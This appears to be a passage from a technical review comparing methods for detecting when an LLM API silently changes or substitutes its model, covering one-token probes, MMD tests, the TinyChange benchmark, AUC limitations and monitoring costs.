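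Other methods ask for one-word answers. When asked for a random number, a model picks some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for numbers, colours, animals and the like in four languages, at an average cost of $0.21 per model. With the full set of questions and a threshold that made the two error rates equal, the test accepted 7.3% of impostors and rejected 7.3% of genuine models. That may be good enough for a single check, but an hourly monitor with this error rate would raise nearly two false alarms a day. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, combined p-values from five such questions. They report high detection rates across 240 substitutions among 16 current models, using 250 requests at a cost of $0.003 to $0.048.

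Both studies looked for replaced models, which MMD also detects easily. An equal-category MMD, like the one Wang and colleagues used on tool choices, could use the same answers at the same price.

### Which changes should count

All 58 versions in TinyChange have altered weights. The benchmark doesn't include changes to the system prompt or temperature, which Hamming MMD detects well, so its results on the benchmark don't reflect that strength. TinyChange also leaves out quantization and faulty servers that handle a few requests.

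The average AUC also depends on the weakest change tested. The 2026 version added noise thousands of times weaker than the weakest in the original, and each change too small for any method to detect pulls the average towards 0.5. Rankings can also change. The algebra questions did far better than MMD overall in the 2025 results, but worse than MMD on finetuning in the 2026 results, which used different settings.

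Many of the smallest changes probably make no difference to users. One finetuning step on one example, at a learning rate of one millionth, is unlikely to alter any answer that matters, though the benchmark does not measure whether it does. In one of the 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer. A team that wants to know whether its users get a different assistant would not want an alarm for some of the changes MMD misses.

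This defence of MMD is only partial, because removing a quarter of a model's weights could well affect users, and MMD did not reliably detect that change with 250 outputs.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test meant to flag a different model but not an honest adjustment to the same one. It flagged 78% of substitutions and 8% of small temperature changes, but also 61% of changes in how much the model reasons. That last figure is a fault for this purpose, but changes in reasoning can matter to users. In 2026, a lower reasoning setting was one of the three causes of a month of complaints from Claude Code users.

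An AUC is also a poor guide to how well a monitor detects changes when it has to keep false alarms rare. If the statistic follows a bell curve of the same width before and after a change, an AUC of 0.9 means that the two curves are 1.8 standard deviations apart. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, such a test detects only about 3% of changes. Another test with the same AUC might detect 80% of changes at that rate and be no better than chance on the rest. The comparisons on TinyChange don't show whether any given method is more like the first test or the second.

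### What the cheap probes leave out

A shift in the probabilities after the letter "x" shows that something in the model or its servers has changed. It doesn't show whether, or how far, the answers to medical questions have moved. MMD on outputs from the task itself estimates that distance, for a given kernel, and its witness function points to the outputs that changed most. Gao and colleagues found that even this distance is only a rough guide to quality.

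The cost comparison also assumes that whoever monitors the model has to pay for its outputs. A company that already logs a million replies a day can run MMD on them without generating more, so it pays for storage, embeddings and the similarity calculations that subsampling reduces. Tests that use the single letter "x" or prompts chosen for their ties would still need separate queries, because the company's users don't send such prompts. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on word counts can also use these logs, and costs almost nothing to run.

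One-token requests have an advantage in detecting rare faults because they are cheap enough to send in large numbers. If 0.8% of requests reach a faulty server, ten requests have an 8% chance of including one of them, and 373 requests have a 95% chance. At the prices in the 2025 paper, 373 requests cost less than one cent. This would work only if the monitor looked for individual outliers instead of comparing averages, and if the fault showed in the first token.

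Chauvin and colleagues recommend their log-probability method as a frequent first check that triggers a more thorough one. At the same prices, an MMD test with 250 new outputs costs about $0.17, so running one after each alarm adds very little to the total cost. But a team that ran MMD only after these alarms would still miss any change that does not affect the first token. Also running MMD once a day would cost about $60 a year.
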